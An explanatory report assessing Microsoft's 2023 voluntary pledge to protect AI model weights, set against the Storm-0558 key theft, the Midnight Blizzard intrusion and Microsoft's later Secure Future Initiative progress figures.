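# Microsoft's pledge to secure AI model weights, and the state-linked intrusions of 2023 and 2024

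## What Microsoft promised, and which models the promise covers

On 21 July 2023, Microsoft and six other companies, including OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about AI. In the third, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from hackers and insiders.

Microsoft's security was already under scrutiny that month because a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had been reading customers' mailboxes. The following winter a second group, Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into Microsoft's own corporate email. The two intrusions reached email, source code and internal systems, but no theft of model weights is publicly known. Whether Microsoft kept its promise about weights is therefore a narrower question than whether it was well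 defended, and the answer depends a good deal on what it promised and for which models.

### Why a stolen copy is gone for good

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it while computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the output improves. The weights hold the results of that training, so a thief who copies them avoids the cost of producing them. A study of how to protect weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. To run a stolen copy, the thief needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout of the network. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

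If someone copies a model's weights, the owner still has the original but cannot delete the copy or see how people use it. A company that offers a model through an API, which sends customers' requests to the company's own servers, can watch for abuse and close accounts. OpenAI told a US government agency, in a comment on open model weights, that it and Microsoft had together detected and disrupted state hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If those hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

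RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A language model from Meta leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. No spy is known to have been involved in either leak. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both cases fit a broad notion of insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach. RAND also noted that discussions of commercial companies often leave out high-priority operations by nation-states, and argued that AI developers have to take them into account. The two threats overlap in practice, since a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee, or steal an employee's login and look like an insider to the company's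 systems.

### The White House text

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full wording. The heading of the third commitment is a promise of effort, to "invest in" safeguards, and is followed by four duties.

Under the pledge, companies will treat the weights as core intellectual property for their business. Taken alone, this commitment only classifies the weights among the secrets whose loss would hurt the company most.

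Microsoft promised to restrict access to the model weights to people "whose job function requires it". As RAND pointed out, most uses of a model do not require the ability to read the whole weights file, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that lets staff, such as chatbot testers, run the model without being able to copy them.

They will set up a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. This is the closest the commitment comes to setting a standard, and the standard is relative. Microsoft has to watch for insider threats to its weights as carefully as it does for its other most valuable secrets, so a company that guarded all its secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still satisfy the wording. But the comparison also makes Microsoft's treatment of its other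 secrets, such as source code, indirect evidence about whether it has kept the pledge.

Finally, the companies promise to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", so that an "unsanctioned release" becomes less likely. Because the promise covers working with the weights, it applies to training clusters and the machines on which engineers test a model, as well as the place where the finished file is stored. The White House named no technical standard or auditor and did not require companies to report on this commitment, so each company judges for itself what is appropriate.

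### What Microsoft added

On the day of the announcement, Microsoft endorsed all of the White House commitments in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* and referred readers to a separate, more specific paper for the details of what it had promised. That paper, dated 19 July, lists fourteen commitments, the sixth of which is about cybersecurity (Microsoft, 2023).

Microsoft promised to encrypt model weights at rest (in storage) and in transit (while moving over a network), "where applicable", but did not explain where encryption would not be applicable. This encryption stops someone who steals a disk or taps a cable from reading the weights. It does much less against an intruder who has taken over an authorised account, because the storage system decrypts the file for anyone who presents valid credentials. Chips also ordinarily need unencrypted weights to run a model,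 so the weights of any working model are decrypted somewhere in memory.

Microsoft also said it would continue to use "strong identity and access control" in its AI environments. It would monitor for unauthorised access to data, exfiltration (the copying of data out of the company's systems) and changes to security settings, whether by insiders or outsiders, and would periodically test whether this detection worked. RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes, and a file that large is harder to copy out unnoticed than a design document. Microsoft promised stricter controls according to risk, "such as when protecting highly capable models", but did not list them. It also promised to publish an annual transparency report with cybersecurity information "as appropriate".

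Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft argued for a law that would license operators of AI datacentres only if they met cybersecurity and physical security requirements. It called highly capable models "crown jewels" that anyone with access could trivially move across borders. This was a proposal for legislators, so Microsoft cannot have broken it, but it is good evidence that the company thought a host bears responsibility for models that run on its machines, whoever built them.

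### The scope clause

The White House commitments apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, along with DALL-E 2 for image generation.

"Current" could mean as of July 2023 or as of whenever somebody asks, and the two readings now cover very different sets of models. If the threshold moves with the industry, the pledge covers only a model that beats everything on the market, which most companies don't have most of the time. If the threshold stays at its 2023 level, the pledge covers more models every year, including ones that count as small and cheap by late 2026. The fixed reading fits the text better, since the White House defined the frontier by "currently released models" and named them. The moving reading also makes some sense, because a fixed threshold eventually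 covers models that no foreign intelligence service would bother to steal.

Companies that signed in September 2023 agreed to a later version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its duties concerning weights are word for word the same as in the July version, but it compares models with the signatory's own most advanced model. Microsoft signed in July, so the industry-wide comparison applies to it.

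Even on the fixed reading, the line excludes GPT-4 itself, the most valuable model Microsoft was offering to customers at the time, because a model has to be more powerful than GPT-4 to count. Microsoft filled this gap in its own paper by promising encryption for "model weights" and monitoring for its AI systems with no such threshold. It kept the threshold language for the extra controls.

In the operative sentence, "unreleased" describes the weights, so a model that millions of people use through an API still has unreleased weights as long as the developer keeps the file to itself. Reading the pledge as ending when a product launches would leave the weights unprotected just when the most machines hold copies of them.

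The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses those laws to decide which of its models need assessment. It is debatable whether any of these laws covers substantially the same issues as the weights commitment. None was in force during the intrusions of 2023 and early 2024, so the pledge applied from 21 July 2023 through the rest of that period.

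### Whose weights Microsoft holds

In 2023 the most important model weights at Microsoft belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft's July paper described highly capable models of its own as ones it "may train itself in the future". In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that Microsoft was the only outside party to receive the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models. According to McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI also trains its frontier models on infrastructure it built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

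The two companies have rewritten their contract twice since. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, expressly including model weights (Microsoft, 2025). Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research were classed separately as "research IP". Microsoft's rights to those were to last through 2030, or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, if that came sooner. This category matters to the pledge because an internal model ahead of anything on sale is in scope on either reading of the clause. The latest terms, announced in April, make the licence non-exclusive and keep the 2032 date (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention weights or research IP, so it leaves unclear what happened to the rights to internal models. The new terms also let OpenAI serve its products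 from any cloud, so Microsoft no longer has to be the only outside company with OpenAI's weights on its servers.

Microsoft's pledge to treat weights as "core intellectual property for their business" is best read as covering any copy Microsoft controls, including the copies of OpenAI's models it runs to serve its own customers. The scope clause defines the covered models by their power and has no ownership condition, and Microsoft has built much of its AI business on its licence to OpenAI's models. One can argue instead that the pledge excludes weights belonging to someone else, and that OpenAI, which signed the same pledge, answers for its own models. Where OpenAI trains a model in its own tenant, its separate area of Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI decides which of its people get in, and Microsoft is responsible for the underlying buildings, hardware and cloud software.

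Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) announced seven in-house Microsoft models in June. The lead model, MAI-Thinking-1, is a "medium-sized" reasoning model that Microsoft trained from scratch and that its blind testers preferred to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Seven more models followed in November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts the company's best coding model, MAI Code 2, slightly behind its rivals, at 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% of that of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a model for defensive security work, beats GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark, but that doesn't make it more powerful overall. The fixed reading of the scope clause plainly covers the strongest of these models, while the moving reading probably covers none of them.

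The weights of the MAI models are mostly private. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* lists only one way to use the model, a private preview on Microsoft's own platform, and no way to download it. But Suleyman also said that the MAI models would be available through outside services such as Fireworks and Baseten, and that developers would be able to tune the weights. If those services run the models on their own servers, people outside Microsoft will have access to the weights, and Microsoft will have to rely partly on contracts to keep that access limited.

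Microsoft publishes the weights of its Phi family of small models for anyone to download, and as RAND observed, securing particular copies of a published model has no value. The same goes for MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's reworking of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Five tests

The White House text and Microsoft's paper together yield five things to look for.

1. Limited access: can only people whose work requires it reach the weights, and can fewer still copy them?
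2. Insider detection: does Microsoft run a programme that would notice an employee or contractor misusing legitimate access, at least as good as the one around its other prized secrets?
3. Secure environment: do the systems where Microsoft stores, trains and runs models keep intruders out, including intruders who have already got into another part of the company?
4. Encryption: does Microsoft encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and what has it exempted under "where applicable"?
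5. Monitoring for theft: would Microsoft see someone copying the weights out, and see it in time to stop them?

The first three come from the White House commitment and the last two from Microsoft's paper, so if Microsoft failed only on encryption, it would break a promise in its paper but not necessarily the White House commitment.

All five concern precautions, so Microsoft could fail every one of them and break the pledge without ever losing a file, if nobody tried to steal one. A theft would be strong evidence of failure but not proof, since a determined state can sometimes beat reasonable defences. A break-in elsewhere in the company, into customers' mailboxes for example, does not by itself show that the weights lacked protection, because Microsoft may keep them in a separate environment with separate accounts. It is evidence about the weights to the extent that both environments relied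 on the same login system, administrators or monitoring team.

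## The stolen signing key of 2023 and the review board's findings

When Microsoft made its pledge in July 2023, it did not know how Storm-0558 had stolen a key to its login system. The group had used the key for weeks to read email at the US State Department and elsewhere. The theft is more relevant to model weights than most break-ins because Microsoft had lost one of its most valuable secrets without noticing.

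### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

When someone signs in to an online service, a login system issues an authentication token, a digital pass that identifies the user. The login system signs the token with a private signing key, which is a secret number, and the service checks the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who acquires the private key can create false tokens that services will accept, as Microsoft explained in *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), so a forger needs no password.

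Microsoft had two login systems, each with its own signing keys. One handled consumer accounts such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, and the other, now called Entra, handled businesses and governments. The fullest account of how Microsoft managed the keys is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts. Microsoft had automated key rotation, the regular replacement of old keys with new ones, in the business system. In the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, staff still rotated keys by hand, and infrequently. They stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, and they had no alerts to tell them when a key was old. Microsoft had meant to retire one consumer key, created in 2016, in March 2021, but it was still valid in May 2023, when Storm-0558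 was using it.

A consumer key should not have worked on business mailboxes. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of its consumer and business login systems in one place, for developers whose applications served both kinds of customer. Those applications now had to check that a signature was genuine and that its key belonged to the right system. Microsoft's code libraries checked only the signature, as Microsoft acknowledged in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). When its email developers switched to the shared list in 2022, they assumed the libraries checked both. From then on, business email accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft does not know how Storm-0558 discovered this but guesses that it was by trial and error.

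The key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, but the group used that access selectively. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims, who included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and a congressman, Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and it could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May 2023, but the board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, since logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

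### How the State Department noticed

The State Department found the intrusion. Its security team had written a custom alert, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual patterns in a log of who had opened which emails. The alert went off on 16 June 2023. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

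Microsoft included that log only in a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was also a victim, it switched on the better logging, but the department could not see earlier activity because Microsoft had not collected the data. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, tests by the US cybersecurity agency CISA indicated that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the log, but customers without the licence could not see them.

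Microsoft first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens, probably from infected devices. It did not realize until 26 June that someone was forging tokens with Microsoft's own key. After Microsoft invalidated the key, it saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggested that the group had no other key.

At a House committee hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended how the intrusion was discovered. He argued that no single organisation can see everything and that a customer reporting an intrusion is "the way it should work" (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). That is reasonable when the evidence lies inside a customer's network, but Microsoft was well placed to spot these forgeries itself. Its own analysts called the use of a consumer key on business tokens an "obvious indicator", because no Microsoft system signs tokens that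 way. Smith conceded that Microsoft should have moved faster to provide logs free instead of charging for them.

### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen and assigned teams to each. The hypotheses ranged from an insider taking the key as Microsoft created it to an adversary using a quantum computer to break the encryption. The investigation was still open nine months after the discovery.

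The most promising lead was an earlier intrusion by the same group. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured an authentication token and replayed it to log in as that engineer. Between April and August 2021, the group searched internal documents for information about identity systems and Azure management. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key, but suspects a connection mainly because it knows of no other time when Storm-0558 got into its network.

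On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that it had completed its technical investigation and explained in detail how it thought the key had been stolen. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. Crash dumps are supposed to omit secrets, but a timing bug had left the key in this one. Staff had then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through the engineer's account. Microsoft said it had not kept logs long enough to have a record of the theft, but called this the most probable route. At the time, *Storm-0558 Update*, a commentary by the cloud security company Wiz, praised Microsoft's transparency but complained that the explanation raised as many questions as it answered.

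Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. Soon after publishing its post about the theft, it realised the post was inaccurate, and it told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft told the board the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw could not judge their own risk. In the correction, Microsoft still named staff errors and the compromised engineer's account as its leading hypothesis.

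Smith told the House committee that this was what had surprised him most in the board's report. His staff had explained that the new information gave customers nothing they could act on. He conceded that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few". Microsoft also didn't fully correct its other pages. In August 2024 it added a note to its original analysis of the intrusion, but left in place an older note stating that it had completed the investigation into the key.

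The AI pledge covers insiders as well as hackers, so it matters whether an employee was involved. Microsoft's insider threat investigation found no evidence of a malicious insider in the 2023 intrusion, and the company told the board that it considered one unlikely. The known facts suggest outsiders, since Storm-0558 had already broken in once and had long targeted login systems. But Microsoft cannot rule out that an employee took the key, because it cannot say how or when the key left its systems.

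### The board's verdict

The Department of Homeland Security published the board's report on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It gave seven grounds:

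1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not detect the theft of the key itself and depended on a customer to notice something wrong.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. It failed to detect that an employee's laptop from a newly acquired company was compromised before letting it connect to the corporate network in 2021.
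5. It left inaccurate public statements about the intrusion uncorrected for months.
6. In January 2024 it disclosed a separate intrusion by another state's hackers, Midnight Blizzard.
7. Its products are so widely used, and so important to national security and the economy, that it has to meet the highest standards.

The board's verdict rests mainly on Microsoft's avoidable errors. The board did not investigate Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft's importance is a reason to expect a lot of the company but doesn't show that it fell short. The board was specific about the errors. If Microsoft had kept rotating keys, by hand or automatically, or had set up an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If its email system had rejected consumer keys, no business or government mailbox would have been exposed. A check for tokens that Microsoft's own software could not have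 produced would probably have caught the forgeries.

Competitors' systems show that such defences were practical. Google had rebuilt its login system after a Chinese espionage campaign in 2009, which its researchers linked to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. It tried to record every token it issued in a database, so that it could recognise a token with no record as a forgery. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys and had them sign every request, with each signature authorising only that action. Oracle required a separate key pair for each customer. With designs like Amazon's and Oracle's, a thief who stole one customer's key would not have got into other customers' accounts. The board based these descriptions on briefings from the competitors, who had an obvious interest in looking better than Microsoft. At the House hearing, Smith objected to competitors sitting on the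 board when it reviewed a company, but a committee member noted that they had been recused. The board's list of participating members includes nobody from Google, Amazon or Oracle.

The board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific timelines, and to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It said cloud providers in general should rotate keys automatically and often, store them in isolated systems, stop charging extra for security logs and promptly correct false statements. They should also log every access to signing keys, keep the records until at least two years after each key goes out of use, and continuously check them for suspicious activity by insiders or outsiders. Such records might have shown Microsoft how and when it lost the 2016 key.

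The board thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation. In his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and promised to act on the 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft. But when asked in person whether Microsoft had drifted away from a 2002 instruction by Bill Gates to put security ahead of new features, as the board had written, Smith said no. He suggested instead that as the number of security specialists grew, other employees had come to leave security to them.

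### Before and after the pledge

The errors that let Storm-0558 in did not breach the AI pledge, because they came before it. The group's access ended in late June 2023, Microsoft (2023) disclosed the intrusion on 11 July, and the White House announced the commitments on 21 July. The intrusion is evidence about Microsoft's security before the pledge. Microsoft had begun repairs by the time the pledge was announced. A week earlier, it reported that it had revoked all the consumer keys active before the incident and issued new ones from better-protected systems.

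When Microsoft pledged to keep model weights in an appropriately secure environment, it did not know how Storm-0558 had stolen the signing key from one of its most sensitive systems, so it could not be sure that it had closed the route. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board still could not say whether the group had also taken other keys and sensitive data.

Microsoft published its misleading account on 6 September, after making the pledge, and left it uncorrected for six months. This didn't break the commitment on weights, which doesn't cover public statements, but it does affect how far to trust Microsoft's own assurances. There is no outside auditor, so most of the evidence on weights has to come from the companies. Microsoft could not support the explanation it published, knew soon afterwards that it was wrong, and corrected it only under pressure from a government panel. No comparable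 panel has a mandate to question Microsoft about model weights.

### From keys to weights

The board's report doesn't mention AI or model weights, so any conclusion about weights is an inference from how Microsoft handled a different kind of secret. The two are comparable in value. The board called signing keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels", and Microsoft had used the same image for highly capable models. A company that left such a powerful key in service for two years past its retirement date might be careless with a model too.

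Microsoft had automated the rotation of its business keys, and found no sign that Storm-0558 had obtained any of them. The stolen key, however, belonged to an old consumer system that Microsoft had been slow to modernise. The servers that run large AI models are much newer, so the neglect of the consumer system is weaker evidence about their security than the key's importance alone would suggest.

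Keys and weights also need different protection. A company can keep a signing key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs tokens itself and never releases the key. The security writer Schneier (2023) argued in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* that the stolen key should have been in one. The board accepted that conventional HSMs may not handle the largest systems, but still wanted companies to isolate their keys and release them as little as possible. Weights cannot stay in such a device, because a company has to load them into the memory of many machines to serve customers, and someone might steal them from any of those machines.

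A key, however, is much easier to carry away than a model. It usually fits in a few kilobytes, roughly a billionth of the space that a frontier model's weights take up. At 100 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take about 22 hours, while copying a key would take less than a thousandth of a second. In a later report, RAND drew a similar contrast between weights, which a developer can centralise on secured servers, and the research insights behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A key is closer to an insight, since it can slip out unnoticed in a log file or a crash dump. Microsoft could therefore have missed the theft of a key and still be able to catch someone copying a model, if it watches for large transfers.

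A company would have to catch anyone stealing its model weights during the theft. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's services to use them, which allowed the State Department to notice the intrusion and warn Microsoft. Microsoft could also cancel the stolen key. The owner of a stolen model can't detect its use in this way or cancel it. Microsoft never detected the theft of the key itself, so its failure to keep adequate records of access to the key is the part of the episode most relevant to weights. The board's advice to log every access, keep the logs for years and check them continuously would apply equally to a model.

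The board found that Storm-0558 could have used the stolen key to get into other applications that accepted consumer tokens or failed to check tokens properly. Microsoft saw forged tokens only in its email services, and neither it nor the board addressed whether any system holding model weights would have accepted one. Microsoft described strong barriers around its production systems in general, including dedicated accounts, special workstations and temporary access rights. If the weights were behind those barriers, a thief with an ordinary engineer's account would have needed another way in. But Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that its own staff let the key pass from a protected environment into one where engineers debug software. AI engineers also move files to test and debug models, and a similar mistake could leave a copy of the weights outside the barriers.

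## The Midnight Blizzard intrusion and the Secure Future Initiative

On 2 November 2023, about three months after the AI pledge, Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security programme. Brad Smith argued for it in Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023), and Microsoft (2023) published the memo in which three senior executives gave staff the engineering details. The executives promised to move the signing keys for the login systems into HSMs and rotate them automatically, with no possibility of human access. They also promised to apply 99 standard security controls to Microsoft's internal tenants by default, but set no deadline for either change. Within weeks, Midnight Blizzard had broken into Microsoft through an internal tenant that lacked a basic protection.

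### From a test account to source code

The group started with a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In its technical account of the attack, Microsoft said that the hackers chose a limited number of accounts, made few attempts and routed their traffic through home internet connections so that the failed logins would not stand out. They eventually guessed the password of an old account in a test tenant. The password was enough to get in because the account did not have multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity.

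The group used a test account to take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Such applications have their own permissions and can read data without a person logging in. The hackers created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to grant the new ones a role that gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online.

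The hackers read what Microsoft (2024) called "a very small percentage" of its corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of employees in the cybersecurity and legal teams. At first they were looking for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. It said that no vulnerability in its products was to blame, which is fair, but the hackers did exploit a weak password and Microsoft's own settings. Microsoft added that its current rules would require MFA if the same tenant were set up today, but it had not applied those rules to the old tenant.

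The stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets, some of which customers had sent to Microsoft. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group was using what it had stolen to gain further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. In February, the group had increased some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, as much as tenfold. In an investor filing made the same day as the disclosure, *Form 8-K/A* (2024), Microsoft warned that further unauthorised access might occur, but reported no material effect on its operations.

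On 11 April, CISA (2024) published an emergency directive to US civilian agencies. CISA wrote in *ED 24-02* that the theft of the agencies' correspondence with Microsoft presented a "grave and unacceptable risk", because the hackers were trying to use login details from the emails to enter customers' systems. Agencies had until 30 April to work out what the stolen emails contained and reset any credentials they knew or suspected the hackers had.

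### What Microsoft said about its AI systems

On 19 January, a week after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft said there was "no evidence" that the group had any access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In a March post, it reversed its position on source code and narrowed its assurance about customers, saying it had found no evidence that "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems have been compromised". This is a narrower claim because a hacker can have some access to a system without compromising it. Microsoft did not mention production systems or AI systems in the March post, or say which internal systems the group had reached.

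The January statement may have been accurate when Microsoft made it, because the company dated the new evidence to "recent weeks". Microsoft may have left AI out of the March statement because it was reporting only what had changed. But it did renew its assurance about customers, and could easily have renewed the one about AI as well. The servers that run AI models for customers are presumably "customer-facing", so the March assurance would cover them. It would not cover the clusters on which engineers train models, or the copies of models they use for research.

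Microsoft's assurance about AI systems therefore rests on one sentence from the first week of the investigation, and part of that sentence was out of date seven weeks later. This is a reason not to treat the January statement as a final finding, though it does not suggest that Midnight Blizzard reached any weights.

### An intrusion during the pledge

Unlike Storm-0558, Midnight Blizzard broke in after Microsoft made the pledge, so the intrusion is evidence about how Microsoft was protecting its secrets while the pledge was in force.

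The Midnight Blizzard intrusion is most relevant to the secure environment test, because the hackers moved from a test tenant into corporate email, and from there into source code. Microsoft may protect model weights with stronger barriers, but in January 2024 it could not rely on its ordinary internal boundaries to contain a skilled group. The intrusion is also relevant to insider detection, because the hackers used a valid account and went unnoticed for weeks.

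The old test application could open executives' mailboxes, though no one needed it to, which shows why access should be limited. If Microsoft had left a similar application with access to a store of model weights, a thief could have used it to reach them without taking over an AI engineer's account.

Microsoft did better at monitoring than in 2023, because it found the intruders itself, in its logs of email activity. But it found them too late to stop the theft. At 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy about 50 terabytes in seven weeks, though a transfer that large should be much easier to spot than someone reading email. The intrusion is not evidence of whether Microsoft encrypted its weights.

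### Security "above all else"

Microsoft expanded SFI on 3 May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. In Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024), the company ranked security above all other features and organised the programme into six pillars:

1. Protect identities and secrets, including signing keys.
2. Protect tenants and isolate production systems.
3. Protect networks.
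4. Protect engineering systems, where staff write and build software.
5. Monitor and detect threats.
6. Accelerate response and remediation when someone finds a weakness.

Microsoft listed 28 goals under these pillars. Many were absolute, such as protecting 100% of user accounts with phishing-resistant MFA and keeping 100% of security logs for at least two years. The board had asked for a plan with specific timelines, but Microsoft attached no dates to the goals. None of them mentions AI models or weights, though the goals for production systems should cover the machines that run models for customers.

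Microsoft also said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress against its security plans. Senior leaders would review progress weekly and the board of directors quarterly. Smith told Congress that June that the company was making cybersecurity part of performance reviews for all staff. Tying pay to security gives executives a reason to fix problems even when the fixes bring in no revenue. But executives also benefit personally from favourable progress figures, which makes outside checks more important.

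The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described Smith as accepting responsibility at times during his appearance but also deflecting criticism. He asked the government to create consequences for states that hack American systems. Such consequences might deter some attacks, but the test account used in the Midnight Blizzard intrusion would still have lacked MFA.

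### Repairs and the failures behind them

Microsoft has repaired its handling of signing keys most thoroughly. It announced in September 2024 that the keys for both its consumer and business login systems were in HSMs and rotated automatically. Its April 2025 progress report repeats this and adds that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted even during processing. By November 2025, according to a Microsoft status page, about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens had also moved, and a standard code library was checking more than 94% of business tokens inside Microsoft. These checks address the flaw that let a consumer key open business mailboxes.

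Microsoft was vaguer about two defences that the board had admired at competitors. It reported "high coverage for critical tokens" in checking tokens against stored records, and separate keys for "many key types", but gave no figures for either. Microsoft says its repairs address the routes it suspects Storm-0558 used, since it never established the actual route.

Microsoft quickly began fixing the missing MFA. By May 2024 it was enforcing MFA by default across more than a million internal tenants, including test tenants. The figures it published after that each cover a different category. In April 2025 it reported phishing-resistant MFA, which an attacker can't defeat by tricking someone into handing over a code, on 92% of "employee productivity accounts". Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that November, gives 99.6% of "employees and devices", and Microsoft's *Securing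 our future* (2026), published in July, gives 99.97% of "user/device pairs".

Coverage is wide, but the three figures do not form a single trend. The latest measure may also miss the kind of account Midnight Blizzard used, because an abandoned test account may have no regular user or device to count. Even a tiny gap in coverage matters, since a password spray can succeed with one weak account. If Microsoft had 300,000 user/device pairs, a 0.03% gap would leave 90 uncovered.

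Microsoft had also removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants by September 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By July 2026, it had removed 1.4 million applications. Each removal eliminates something an attacker could use to reach other systems, but the totals don't show how many risky applications remain.

Two other figures relate more directly to the weaknesses behind the intrusion. In November 2025 Microsoft was 78% of the way through a programme to reduce applications' high-level privileges. Such privileges had let the intruders reach executives' email through a test application. By July 2026 Microsoft had reached 98.7% on "cross-boundary credential isolation", which should stop an intruder from using credentials found in one tenant to enter another.

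Some of the other measures fit the intrusion less well. Microsoft reported finding and fixing 99.5% of live secrets in code, but Midnight Blizzard got its secrets from email. Nearly all changes to production code now require proof that a real person is making them. That would hinder an intruder who wanted to plant something in the code, but not one who only wanted to read it, and stealing weights requires only read access. Microsoft has also cut back permanent administrator access to its engineering systems and makes staff request higher privileges when they need them, which is more relevant to weight theft.

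Microsoft has also been improving its logs, which it had not kept long enough to trace the stolen key. By November 2025, six of its seven major categories of security log met its minimum retention standard, and more than 72% of its services recorded events in the standard format.

### Counting the objectives

Microsoft also publishes an overall tally of its objectives.

| Progress report | Total objectives | Reached target | Nearing completion | Significant progress |
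|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 28 | no such category | 5 | 11 |
| November 2025 | 28 | no such category | 5 | 12 |
| July 2026 | not stated | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The middle row comes from Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and the last from its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The July report puts 18 objectives in the three named categories but gives no total. If there were still 28 objectives, ten had yet to make what Microsoft considers significant progress, compared with twelve in April 2025. That is slow movement over 15 months, though an objective can improve substantially without changing category.

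The total may no longer be 28. Microsoft's status page for the November 2025 report already listed 29 objectives, including one on network perimeters that was not among the May 2024 goals, and Microsoft warned there that objectives "might shift over time". Microsoft had also dropped "100%" from the goals. For example, in 2024 it promised to protect "100% of user accounts" with phishing-resistant MFA, and on the later page it promised to protect "user accounts". Microsoft may still be working towards 100% internally, but "reached their target state" is hard to interpret when the published goal no longer contains a number.

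### Attacks on customers' own servers

In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. The flaws did not affect the version Microsoft runs in its own cloud.

These attacks reflect badly on the software Microsoft sells, and they were serious for the organisations that ran it. They are much weaker evidence than the Midnight Blizzard intrusion about how well Microsoft can protect model weights, because the hackers broke into customers' servers and did not have to get past the defences around Microsoft's internal systems.

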